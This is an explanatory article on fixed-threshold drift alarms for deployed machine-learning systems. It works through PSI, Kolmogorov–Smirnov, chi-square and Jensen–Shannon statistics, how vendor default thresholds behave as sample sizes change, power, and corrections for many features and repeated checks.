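# What fixed-threshold drift alarms show about changes in deployed AI systems

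## What a drift alarm compares and where its threshold comes from

A drift alarm is an automatic warning that the data passing through a deployed machine-learning system have moved away from the data its operators treat as normal. Banks have long used such alarms on credit scorecards, models that score a loan applicant's risk of default, and the large cloud providers now build them into their machine-learning platforms. Software computes a number from two samples of data and sends a message when that number crosses a threshold set in advance.

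Operators monitor the data because they often cannot measure the model's errors. A bank has a borrower's application form immediately but learns whether the borrower defaults only months or years after the loan. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to an open-source library called Alibi Detect, explains that operators can monitor a model's performance directly when they have the correct answers, and otherwise have to rely on the distribution of the data.

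### The parts of an alarm

The first part is the reference window, the data that represent normal operation. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends using training data as the reference for a model's inputs and validation data, which the developers held back from training, as the reference for its predictions. The second part is the current window, the recent data being checked. By default, Microsoft makes this window as long as the interval between checks, so a weekly job reads the past week. The third part is a statistic that reduces the difference between the windows to one number, and the fourth is a threshold that separates the values that trigger an alert from those that do not. The last part is a response, which may be an email to the model's owner or, if the operator has configured it, an automatic retraining job.

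The choice of reference window affects whether an alarm detects gradual drift. The feature-monitoring service described in Google Cloud's *Monitor features* compares each snapshot of the data with the previous one, so the reference moves with the data. If one category gains five percentage points with each run, no single comparison comes near the service's default threshold of 0.3, even though the category has gained fifty points after ten runs. A fixed reference would expose that slow change, but the alarm would keep firing after the data had stabilized at its new level.

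Some changes don't affect the drift statistic. Evidently, another open-source monitoring library, filters out empty values before it compares two columns, and its documentation recommends a separate test for the number of empty values. If half the entries in a field go blank and the rest keep their old distribution, the drift test won't detect the change.

### What may have changed

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the correct output stays the same. For example, more young people apply for loans, but a young applicant with a given record is as likely to repay as before. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, so an applicant with the same record is now more or less likely to repay. Many tools use "drift" instead of "shift" in both names, and call any change in the inputs "data drift" or "feature drift". Seldon adds prior drift, a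 change in how often each correct output occurs. Its example is a pneumonia outbreak, during which a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before.

Outputs can drift as well. The "target drift" check described in DataRobot's *Set up data drift monitoring* tracks the distribution of the model's own predictions, not the correct answers, despite its name. It will show no drift if the world changes but the distribution of predictions stays the same.

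Model change is an alteration of the system itself, such as its weights, instructions, settings or serving software. A monitor on the inputs cannot detect it, since users may keep sending the same requests. A monitor on the outputs can, but it cannot distinguish a changed model from a changed stream of requests unless someone holds the requests fixed. The term "model drift" is used for both changed and unchanged models. Coralogix's *A Practical Introduction to Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses it for an unchanged model that becomes less accurate as the world moves away from the data it was built on. Other writers use it for a hosted model that its provider has altered. It is worth finding out which is meant, because the first calls for retraining and the second for asking the provider or going back a version.

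### The statistics, with one calculation by hand

The population stability index, or PSI, compares two distributions bin by bin. With q<sub>j</sub> for the share of the reference window in bin j, p<sub>j</sub> for the share of the current window, and B bins,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{B}(p_j-q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

This example uses a scorecard with five score bands, with boundaries set so that each band held a fifth of the applicants in the reference window. The current shares are invented.

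| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | Log of current/reference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 | +0.182 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.223 | 0.009 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.126** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so their product is never negative and changes in different bands can't cancel out. Bands 1 and 5 each moved by ten percentage points, but band 5 contributes more because its share halved, which is a larger change in ratio than band 1's rise by half.

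Because PSI is sensitive to ratios, it becomes infinite when a category appears in one window and not in the other, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) writes the formula so that it skips any bin with no current data. This keeps PSI finite but leaves out the contribution of a category that has vanished.

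The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on cumulative shares. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions F:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{current}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

In the example, the cumulative shares are 0.30, 0.54, 0.74, 0.90 and 1 in the current window and 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1 in the reference, so D, the largest gap between them, is 0.14. A comparison table in *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, from the manual for NannyML, a third open-source library, lists the test as insensitive to changes in the tails, which is a drawback when the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

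The chi-square test, for categories, squares the differences and divides each by the share one expected. If one treats the reference shares as exact, then for n current records

$$\chi^2=n\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{(p_j-q_j)^2}{q_j}$$

which comes to 0.116 times n for the five bands. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* describes the variant that allows for chance in both windows, and warns that small changes in rare categories can move the statistic a good deal, because the expected count stands in the denominator.

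Four other measures turn up often:

- Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth; for a single numerical feature it equals the area between the two cumulative curves.
- Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The divergence under the root cannot exceed the logarithm of 2, which keeps it numerically stable in extreme cases, whereas a single bin can dominate PSI, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out.
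- Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the averages of the two samples after a mathematical function, the kernel, has mapped every record into a richer space. It takes all features together, and so can pick up a change in how they combine even where each one looks the same as before.
- A classifier-based test measures how well a model trained for the purpose can tell reference records from current ones.

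To check text for drift, software must first turn the words into numbers. Alibi Detect does this with a language model's internal representations, and Seldon concedes that the choice of representation strongly affects which drift the test detects.

### Distance thresholds and significance thresholds

Suppose the current shares in the table come from 50 applicants. PSI is 0.126 and chi-square is 5.8. If the same shares came from 500 applicants, PSI would still be 0.126, but chi-square would be 58. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a chi-square at least this large if nothing had changed. It is about 0.21 for 5.8 and almost zero for 58. An alarm with a significance threshold of 0.05 would therefore fire at 500 applicants but not at 50, whereas a distance threshold on PSI would give the same result for both.

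A distance threshold sets how large the observed difference must be to set off the alarm, without accounting for how much of that difference is due to chance. A significance threshold limits how often chance alone sets off the alarm, but the alarm may still go off for a difference too small to matter. Seldon calls the significance threshold the desired false-positive rate, which is accurate for a single test whose assumptions hold. The usual PSI cut-offs don't account for sampling noise, although PSI's sampling distribution is known.

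Those cut-offs come from credit scoring. The earliest reference to PSI that Potgieter and colleagues found is a 1994 work by Lewis, who also coined the name. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 needs a closer look, and a value above 0.25 indicates a material change that may require rebuilding the model. He formulated no statistical hypothesis, and the bands do not refer to the number of records or to any particular size of shift. Textbooks repeated the cut-offs, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) takes the same two numbers from a 2006 book by Siddiqi. The wording seems to have become firmer with repetition. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, report the top band as "significant change, action required". Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit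 Risk*, state that nobody derived the thresholds from a statistical model.

The 0.25 threshold may still suit the portfolios Lewis had in mind, but there is no guarantee that it will suit a hospital, a chatbot or even another bank.

Makers of monitoring tools have since added defaults of their own. Evidently changes its method with the amount of data. If the reference window has 1,000 rows or fewer, the library runs a significance test on each column and reports drift at a p-value of 0.05 or below. Above 1,000 rows it switches to a distance threshold of 0.1, on normalised Wasserstein distance for numbers and Jensen–Shannon distance for categories. The rule counts rows in the reference window only. An operator with 10,000 reference rows and 50 current ones therefore gets the distance threshold, just where chance in the small window is likely to matter. For text, Evidently trains a classifier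 and, with the larger reference, reports drift when its ROC AUC exceeds 0.55. (ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random current text above a random reference text, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives 0.3 as the default threshold for every feature. For categorical features, the threshold applies to the largest change in any category's share. For numerical features, it applies to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*, which documents Amazon's SageMaker platform, shows a threshold of 0.1 on the largest gap between cumulative distributions. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, and the threshold is set on the statistic itself rather than on a p-value. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* gives PSI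 cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 and advises users to reconsider them based on how well they track the model's performance.

NannyML's *Thresholds* describes a different method. The library splits the reference window into chunks, computes the statistic for each, and sets its limits three standard deviations above and below the mean, so the limits are wider when the statistic varied more between chunks. Chi-square is an exception and keeps its p-value. Version 0.8.5 of NannyML still used a fixed limit of 0.1 for Jensen–Shannon distance.

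Applied to the five score bands, the fixed distance thresholds disagree.

| Rule | Value for the five bands | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, PSI of 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.126 | look closer |
| Minitab, PSI of 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.126 | moderate difference |
| Evidently, Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1 | 0.12 | alarm |
| AWS, largest cumulative gap of 0.1 | 0.14 | alarm |
| Google Cloud, largest change in a share of 0.3 | 0.10 | no alarm |
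| Google Cloud, Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.3 | about 0.02 | no alarm |

An operator can change all of these settings, and platforms also differ in how they combine results from individual columns. According to Evidently's *Customize Data Drift*, the library declares drift for a whole dataset when half of its columns have drifted, so a large change in one column may not affect the overall result. DataRobot marks a deployment as "Failing" when one feature of high importance passes the limit. One platform may therefore report drift while another reports none for the same week of data.

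### From a changed distribution to harm

People take an alarm to mean that the distribution has changed, that the model now performs worse, or that someone may be harmed. The statistics above provide direct evidence only about the first.

The five-band example shows that a change in distribution, a loss to the lender and a drop in the model's accuracy need not occur together. If the scorecard predicts default rates of 12, 6, 4, 2 and 1 per cent from the lowest band to the highest, and those predictions hold in both windows, the shift in the table raises the overall default rate from 5.0 to 6.3 per cent. The lender may lose money, but the model is as accurate within each band as it was. If the shift is reversed, so that the current shares are 0.10, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30, PSI is again 0.126, but the default rate falls to 3.7 per cent. If instead a fifth of the applicants remain in each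 band and the default rate in the lowest band doubles to 24 per cent, PSI is zero, although the model now predicts only half of that band's default rate.

With an added assumption, a distance can support a statement about consequences. Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first state the largest change it will tolerate in any category's share. They show that the overall default rate can then move by no more than that tolerance times the sum of the categories' default rates. For the five bands, a tolerance of 0.10 gives a limit of 2.5 percentage points. The limit assumes that each band's default rate stays the same (covariate shift), so it does not cover the doubling of the default rate in the lowest band, which changes no band's share.

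The second conclusion requires separate evidence. Microsoft provides a separate signal for model performance, which requires the correct answers. Even measured performance is not enough to establish the third conclusion, because average accuracy can hold steady while errors become concentrated in one small group of people, and a language model can correctly answer a request it should have refused.

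A false alarm is an alarm raised when the distribution has not changed. A harmful shift is a real change that raises error or harm beyond a stated tolerance, and a harmless shift is a real change that does not. A miss occurs when a change the operator wanted to detect raises no alarm, so what counts as a miss depends on why the operator installed the alarm. A monitor of applicant mix is working correctly when it raises no alarm over the doubled default rate, but this is still a miss for a bank that relied on the monitor to catch bad predictions.

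Vendors use these terms more loosely. DataRobot advises users to exclude features they expect to drift, to avoid "false alarms". But those alarms are correct, because the features have changed, and whether the change is harmless still has to be shown.

Data from real loans show how hard it can be to assign an alarm to one of these classes. Burakov and Sudjianto computed weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries in a public set of loan applications. The index spiked in April 2020, when lockdown cut the volume to as few as 82 applications in a week, and from May onward it stayed moderately but persistently high. They put error bands around the weekly values and attributed the spike to the small sample and the later rise to real drift. Their explanation of the later rise is well supported, but their explanation of the spike goes slightly further than the wide error band justifies. 82 applications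 are too few to show that the applicants had stayed the same, and a lockdown is a fair reason to suspect that they had not. Their advice to treat a PSI alert as "a hypothesis, not a verdict" fits the spike better. The rise from May shows that the applicants' credit inquiries had changed, but not whether the lender's model had become any worse at predicting who would repay.

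## Theory of a single test as the sample grows

A fixed cut-off on PSI sets off too many alarms in small windows and too few in large ones. Potgieter and colleagues argue that banks following the usual rule therefore rebuild their scorecards too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. A significance threshold has the opposite fault. It misses serious changes when there are few records and, with enough records, sets off alarms for changes too small to matter. Both faults arise because sampling noise shrinks as the windows grow, at a rate that can be calculated for PSI.

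### PSI when nothing has changed

Suppose the reference window holds n records, the current window holds m, and both come from the same distribution. The share of records in each bin will still differ a little between the windows by chance, and PSI will be above zero because these differences can't cancel out.

How far above follows from a short derivation. When two shares are close, ln(p<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>) is roughly (p<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>)/q<sub>j</sub>, which turns PSI into a sum of squares:

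$$\mathrm{PSI}\approx\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{(p_j-q_j)^2}{q_j}$$

If bin j has the true share π<sub>j</sub> in both windows, the gap between its two observed shares has mean zero and variance π<sub>j</sub>(1 − π<sub>j</sub>)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by π<sub>j</sub> leaves an average contribution of (1 − π<sub>j</sub>)(1/n + 1/m). The true shares add up to 1, so the sum over all B bins is

$$E[\mathrm{PSI}]\approx(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

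The shape of the distribution has dropped out, and only the number of bins and the two sample sizes remain. Yurdakul and Naranjo went further and found the whole distribution of PSI in the absence of drift. As both windows grow,

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\mathrm{PSI}\;\longrightarrow\;\chi^2_{B-1}$$

where the right-hand side is the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is B − 1, in agreement with the derivation above.

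When the reference window is large enough to treat its shares as exact, 1/n is effectively zero and m times PSI follows the same distribution. The table applies this to ten bins. Its last two columns give the proportion of unchanged windows that would cross Lewis's cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25.

| Current records | Mean PSI | 95% point | Above 0.10 | Above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
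| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 2% | almost never |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 | almost never | almost never |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | almost never | almost never |

At 50 records, the average PSI for a window with no real change is high enough to prompt a closer look, and nearly one in five such windows has a PSI high enough to prompt rebuilding the model. At 1,000 records, a PSI of 0.10 almost certainly reflects a real change. The lockdown week, with 82 loan applications, is near the top of the table. With ten bins and a large reference, chance alone would give an average PSI of 0.11 for a week of that size, and a value above 0.21 in one week out of twenty.

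The average PSI without drift also rises with the number of bins. With 100 current records, it is 0.09 for ten bins and 0.19 for twenty, so an analyst who adds bins to see finer changes also gets more false alarms unless they raise the cut-off.

Yurdakul and Naranjo propose a cut-off that varies with sample size, set at the value that PSI exceeds by chance in 5 per cent of comparisons. It equals (1/n + 1/m) times the 95% point of the chi-square distribution, where n and m are the numbers of records in the two windows. For ten bins, the cut-off is 0.338 when both windows hold 100 records, 0.169 at 200, 0.085 at 400 and 0.034 at 1,000. The familiar thresholds are about right only for certain sample sizes, such as 100 records against 200 for 0.25, and 200 against 1,000 for 0.10. The choice of cut-off matters because a high PSI at an American bank may lead to an internal investigation or an audit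 by the Federal Reserve, as Yurdakul (2018) mentions in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, the dissertation that preceded the article.

The factor nm/(n + m) is easy to get wrong. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, examines the error of multiplying PSI by m alone, as if the reference were exact, when both windows are samples of the same size. The correct multiplier is then m/2, so the operator's statistic is twice as large as it should be. Ba simulated 10,000 pairs of windows with five categories and no drift at each of several sizes. With 1,000 records per window, the correct multiplier set off an alarm in 5.0 per cent of pairs and the wrong one in 31.6 per cent, against a theoretical 31.5. For ten bins, the theoretical false-alarm rate with the wrong multiplier is about 49 per cent. The error matters much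 less with a long reference than when an operator compares one week with the week before. If the reference holds ten times as many records as the current window, the false-alarm rate for five categories rises only from 5 to about 7 per cent.

According to Ba, 8m times the Jensen–Shannon divergence also follows the chi-square distribution when nothing has changed and the reference is exact. We can use this to check Evidently's default threshold of 0.1 for Jensen–Shannon distance when the reference is long and the current window is short. For a feature with ten categories and 50 current rows, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.15, and the alarm would fire in roughly nine out of ten unchanged windows.

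### PSI when something has changed

If the distribution has changed, PSI approaches the positive value given by the true bin shares as the windows grow. The scatter around that value shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

The five score bands in the scorecard example have a PSI of 0.126. If applicants keep arriving in those proportions and the reference is exact, the variance formula in Ba gives PSI a standard error of 0.032 for 500 applicants, 0.010 for 5,000 and 0.003 for 50,000. At 5,000, nearly all windows yield a PSI between 0.10 and 0.15, so an alarm set at 0.10 fires almost every time and an alarm set at 0.25 almost never fires. More data make both outcomes more certain. The outcome stays unpredictable only when the shift lies exactly on the cut-off, in which case the alarm fires about half the time regardless of window size.

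A bank with a million customers and a cut-off of 0.25 will therefore get no alarm from a shift with a true PSI of 0.2, whether it lasts a month or ten years. Whether this is a fault depends on how large a change can stay below the cut-off. If a category makes up 10 per cent of the reference window and grows while all the others shrink in proportion, PSI reaches 0.10 only when the category's share has risen to about 21 per cent, and 0.25 at about 29 per cent. A rare category that starts at 0.1 per cent of records has to grow about thirtyfold, to 3 per cent, before PSI reaches 0.10, and about sixtyfold before it reaches 0.25.

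That tolerance may be sensible for a credit portfolio, because such a small group of applicants can hardly change the overall default rate. It is much harder to defend if the rare category is the requests that could do serious damage.

### P-values and ever smaller differences

A significance test multiplies the observed distance by the sample size and compares the result with a fixed threshold. For PSI the multiplier is nm/(n + m), and with ten bins the product has to exceed 16.9 for an alarm at the 5 per cent level. If the true PSI is above zero by any amount, the product grows without limit as the windows grow, so the alarm eventually fires.

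*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives an example with 100,000 customers at development and another 100,000 at review. Men made up 50 per cent of the first group and 50.5 per cent of the second. A KS test, calibrated on a million simulated samples, returned a p-value of 0.15 per cent, so the population counts as unstable at any usual significance level. This calculation treats the reference shares as exact. Allowing for chance in both windows raises the p-value to about 2.5 per cent, which still triggers an alarm at the 5 per cent level. PSI for the same change is 0.0001. Windows of this size are common. According to the paper, a typical South African bank easily scores more than 10,000 applicants a month for a new product, and departments that calculate loan-loss provisions often rescore millions of customers. Classical tests are rare in scorecard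 monitoring, which the paper attributes to sample size.

The KS test raises an alarm at a smaller gap between the two windows' cumulative distributions as the windows grow. For a continuous feature and two windows of m records each, the standard large-sample formula for the gap needed at the 5 per cent level is 1.36 times the square root of 2/m.

| Records in each window | Gap that sets off the alarm |
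|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

A hundred times more data makes the test ten times more sensitive. AWS's fixed threshold of 0.1 on the same gap matches the 5 per cent level only at about 370 records per window. In smaller windows it produces more false alarms than the significance test, and in larger ones it does not flag differences that the significance test would.

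One small change is enough to set the two kinds of threshold against each other. Suppose a category's share rises from 10 to 11 per cent, and the observed shares happen to equal the true ones. With the category in one bin and everything else in the other,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=0.01\ln\frac{0.11}{0.10}+(-0.01)\ln\frac{0.89}{0.90}\approx 0.0011$$

This calculation does not use the sample size. The usual test for two proportions divides the difference of 0.01 by its standard error, which does depend on the size of the windows. The test raises an alarm at the 5 per cent level if the resulting z-score exceeds 1.96.

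| Records in each window | PSI | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 7.3 | below 10<sup>−12</sup> |

The change is equally large and equally serious in all three rows, and the distance threshold never comes close to firing. The significance threshold does not fire at 1,000 records but does at 10,000, and at 100,000 the test leaves no reasonable doubt that the share has changed.

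Ba takes the significance test's side in this disagreement, using an invented week of traffic at a banking chatbot. Questions about account balances rise from 25 to 33 per cent of requests, with 5,000 requests in each week and five categories. PSI is 0.036, well inside the band that the usual rule calls little change. Multiplied by 2,500 it comes to about 90, against a critical value of 9.5. Ba concludes that the fixed bands are misleading. But the test establishes only that the change is real, and on Ba's own scale of effect sizes it is a small one that calls for no emergency response. The low PSI and the tiny p-value are both correct. (In a second example, Ba finds a PSI of 0.061 where the listed shares give 0.20, so the usual rule would have reported a moderate change there and not the "little change" that Ba criticises.)

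The review disagrees, and expects most practitioners to agree that a rise of half a percentage point in the share of men is no sign of an unstable population. That is fair for the sex of loan applicants, but not for every small difference. If a dangerous kind of request doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of traffic, PSI is 0.0007, while a test for two proportions with about 23,500 requests in each window has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Neither PSI nor the p-value shows which small differences matter, so someone who knows how the system is used has to judge that.

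The review proposes using an effect size instead. This measure divides each category's change in share by the square root of q<sub>j</sub>(1 − q<sub>j</sub>), then averages the results, weighted by the reference shares. The half-point change gives 0.01 for any number of customers, far below the suggested limit of 0.1. This removes the oversensitivity to trivial changes, but the measure is still a distance with a fixed threshold. Like PSI, it converges to its true value as the sample grows, and chance inflates it in small windows.

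### Power, and what silence is worth

The power of a test is the probability that it fires when a change of a given size has happened. For the rise from 10 to 11 per cent, with a significance threshold of 0.05, the power is about 11 per cent when each window holds 1,000 records, 64 per cent at 10,000 and nearly 100 per cent at 100,000.

An operator might initially put the probability of such a rise at 50 per cent. With 1,000 records per window, the test raises no alarm in 95 per cent of cases if nothing has changed and in 89 per cent if the share has risen, so the absence of an alarm lowers the operator's probability only to 48 per cent. With 20,000 records per window, the power is about 90 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers the operator's probability to roughly 10 per cent. An alarm is also weaker evidence of a rise when power is low. It raises the operator's probability to 69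 per cent with 1,000 records and to about 95 per cent with 20,000.

Ba turns this into a working rule. An operator should first name the smallest change that matters in practice, calculate the test's power to detect it, and treat silence as uninformative if the power is below 80 per cent. The rule is sound, but the 80 per cent cutoff is only a convention, since at 79 per cent silence still raises the odds of no change against change more than fourfold. Most operators need to do some extra work to apply the rule, because a dashboard that displays a p-value may not display the power.

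The same calculation, run backwards, gives the size of window an operator needs. For one category whose share moves from q to p, two equal windows have 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level when each holds about

$$m\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{q(1-q)+p(1-p)}{(p-q)^2}$$

records. That comes to roughly 14,700 for a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. Because the difference enters as a square, half the rise needs about four times the data, or some 58,000 records per window.

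More current data can't always make up for a short reference. With only 5,000 reference records, chance in the reference alone keeps the power against a rise from 10 to 11 per cent below about two-thirds, even if the current window is unlimited. To reach 80 per cent the reference must hold more than about 7,100 records. Ba proves a general version for measures of divergence. If D is the size of drift the operator wants to detect, V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> are the variances that the reference and current windows contribute, and c depends on the significance level and the desired power, the current window needs at least

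$$m\gtrsim\frac{c^2\,n\,V_2}{nD^2-c^2V_1}$$

records. When the denominator is zero or negative, no current window is large enough and the operator has to lengthen the reference first.

In the chatbot example, with 5,000 reference requests and a target power of 90 per cent, Ba's formula requires 2,418 current requests to detect a drift of 0.015 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (PSI is the sum of this divergence taken in both directions.) An ordinary chi-square test requires only about 570 by the standard power calculation. The numbers differ because Ba's formula is for a different statistic, the estimated divergence divided by its standard error. As Ba acknowledges, that statistic has no valid false-alarm rate, because its standard error falls to zero when nothing has changed.

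Ba's simulated power figures also need care, and the large-sample formulas are the safer guide to planning. For a divergence of 0.005, five categories and 1,000 records per window, the simulated power of the likelihood-ratio test, a close relative of the chi-square test, is 11 per cent. The large-sample law that Ba quotes for the same test gives about 40 per cent.

Ba advises operators to report every significant result with the estimated distance, its confidence interval and the categories responsible. The interval is the most useful addition, because an operator can compare it with the largest change the system can tolerate. An alarm is justified if the whole interval is above that limit, and reassurance if it is all below. If the interval includes the limit, more data are needed to tell. Potgieter and colleagues build a tolerance into the test itself, so that a larger sample no longer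 makes a trivial shift significant.

### What the theory assumes

The chi-square law is an approximation that requires a large enough expected number of records in each bin. The usual minimum, known as Cochran's rule, is five. In Ba's simulations with five categories and the correct multiplier, the false-alarm rate was 5.8 per cent at 100 records per window and 5.1 per cent at 500, so the error is small when the bins are well filled. A window of 50 records in ten equal bins only just meets the rule, so the first row of the PSI table above is rough.

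For smaller counts, an operator can replace the formula with simulation. In the procedure described in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the operator draws m records at random from the reference shares, computes the statistic, repeats this many times, and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5 per cent of the repetitions exceed. The method works for PSI, the KS statistic and almost any other distance. It also handles features with few distinct values, for which the textbook KS formula is too cautious. For the half-point change in the share of men, that formula gives a p-value of about 1.3 per cent, while simulation gives 0.15 per cent. The simulation redraws only the current window, so it treats the reference shares as exact, the same assumption that raised Ba's false-alarm rate to 32 per cent.

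The law does not hold when a bin is empty. With 50 records in ten equal bins, at least one bin is empty in about 5 per cent of windows, and PSI is then infinite or, in software that skips such bins, too low. This can also happen in large samples. In one of the review's simulated data sets, with 10,000 customers per window, the feature for outstanding debt had a bin for very large balances that held no customers at development and a handful at review. PSI for the feature was infinite although its distribution had not changed. Ba recommends the bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence for data with small categories.

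The bins must also be fixed before anyone looks at the current data. An analyst who adjusts the boundaries until the two windows look different will find a difference more often than the chi-square law predicts. Even with properly fixed bins, PSI misses movement within a bin. If every applicant in an income band moves from its bottom to its top, all the shares stay the same and PSI is zero at any sample size. The review therefore advises banks to test the ungrouped values alongside the bins, as an early sign that the data are moving towards a boundary.

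The law applies to a single comparison of independent records. Ten requests from one user carry less information than ten requests from ten users, and an alarm that runs every week has many chances to fire by accident.

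## Theory of testing many features again and again

With a significance threshold of 0.05, an unchanged feature has a 5 per cent chance of setting off the alarm at each check. The chance that at least one of w independent checks fires without cause is

$$1-(1-0.05)^w$$

which is 51 per cent for 14 features and over 99 per cent for 100. Repetition over time has the same effect. A single feature, checked daily on fresh data, raises at least one false alarm in 30 days with probability 79 per cent. If a platform checks 100 unchanged features daily, its operators can expect about 150 false alarms a month.

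People stop reading alarms that arrive this often. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day. They abandoned the statistical alerts and went back to choosing what to inspect by intuition, such as following up on something they had heard on the news. On days with few alerts, they could not tell whether public health was stable or the thresholds were badly set.

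### Correcting for many features

The table lists invented p-values for six features of a loan application, sorted from smallest to largest. Four of them are below 0.05.

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit inquiries | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | Income | 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | Loan amount | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
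| 4 | Age | 0.044 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | Region | 0.210 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | Years in job | 0.640 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of features, here six, and uses the result, 0.0083, as the threshold for each feature. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the six to at most 5 per cent, however the features depend on one another. Only credit inquiries meet this threshold.

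The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure multiplies 0.0083 by each feature's rank to set its limit. The operator finds the lowest row whose p-value is within its limit and flags that feature and every feature above it. Here that row is loan amount (0.021 against 0.025), so the operator also flags income, even though its p-value is slightly over its own limit. If the p-values are independent, or have some kinds of positive dependence, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the alarms raised, at or below 5 per cent.

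Both corrections make tests miss more real changes. With 20,000 records in each window, an uncorrected test has about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. Bonferroni lowers that chance to 64 per cent with 14 features and 41 per cent with 100. Restoring it to 90 per cent with 100 features takes about 43,000 records per window. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a simulation of 30-day monitoring cycles, also found that Bonferroni often reduced sensitivity.

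Benjamini–Hochberg misses fewer changes when many features change together, because each small p-value loosens the limit for the next. If only one feature out of 100 has changed, its p-value usually has to be below 0.0005, the same limit as under Bonferroni. An operator worried about a dangerous change in a single feature therefore gains little from Benjamini–Hochberg and would do better to test that feature separately at its own threshold.

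Evidently's rule that at least half the columns must drift to trigger an alarm is a much stricter correction. With 14 independent features and a 5 per cent test on each, it produces a false alarm about twice in a million checks, but no change confined to six features can trigger it.

Features are rarely independent. *Data Gluttony* (2025) simulated a set of tests with highly correlated statistics and a set of independent ones, 10,000 times each. Both sets had a false rejection rate of about 5.1 per cent. The correlated set was less likely to produce any false rejections, but those it produced tended to occur together. Five alarms on the same morning may therefore come from a single sampling accident that affected five related features.

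None of this stops false alarms from accumulating over time. If an operator applies Bonferroni to 14 independent features every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is still 78 per cent.

### Run length

Monitoring has no planned end, so 0.05 can't be divided by the total number of checks. Statisticians instead use the run length, which is the expected number of checks until a false alarm. For independent checks, it is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate of each check, or 20 at a threshold of 0.05. Individual runs vary widely, and about half end by the fourteenth check. With 14 features, each tested at 0.05 without correction, the run length falls to about two checks.

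Many methods measure the run between false alarms in records rather than checks. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, warn that one false alarm per 100 observations may be far too many if each one forces a retraining. They suggest that a rate of one in 5,000 may be needed before an operator can trust an alarm. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 requests a day and tests after each would still have two false alarms a day.

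A long run length is weak evidence that a particular alarm is true. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any procedure with a finite run length will eventually fire on an unchanged system. If the system never changes and the operator reports a change at the first alarm, that report is certain to be false, even if the alarm took 10,000 observations to arrive. To judge an alarm, the operator also needs some idea of how often real changes happen.

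### Overlapping windows, repeated users and weekly cycles

The formulas above assume that each check uses fresh, independent records. Many monitors instead keep a sliding window of the latest records and retest it whenever a new record arrives. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, ran a KS test in this way on unchanged data, at a significance level chosen to give a run length of 1,000. The actual run length was 11 times the intended length with a window of 100 records, and 72 times with a window of 500. Consecutive windows share all but one record, so if one raises no alarm, the next probably won't either.

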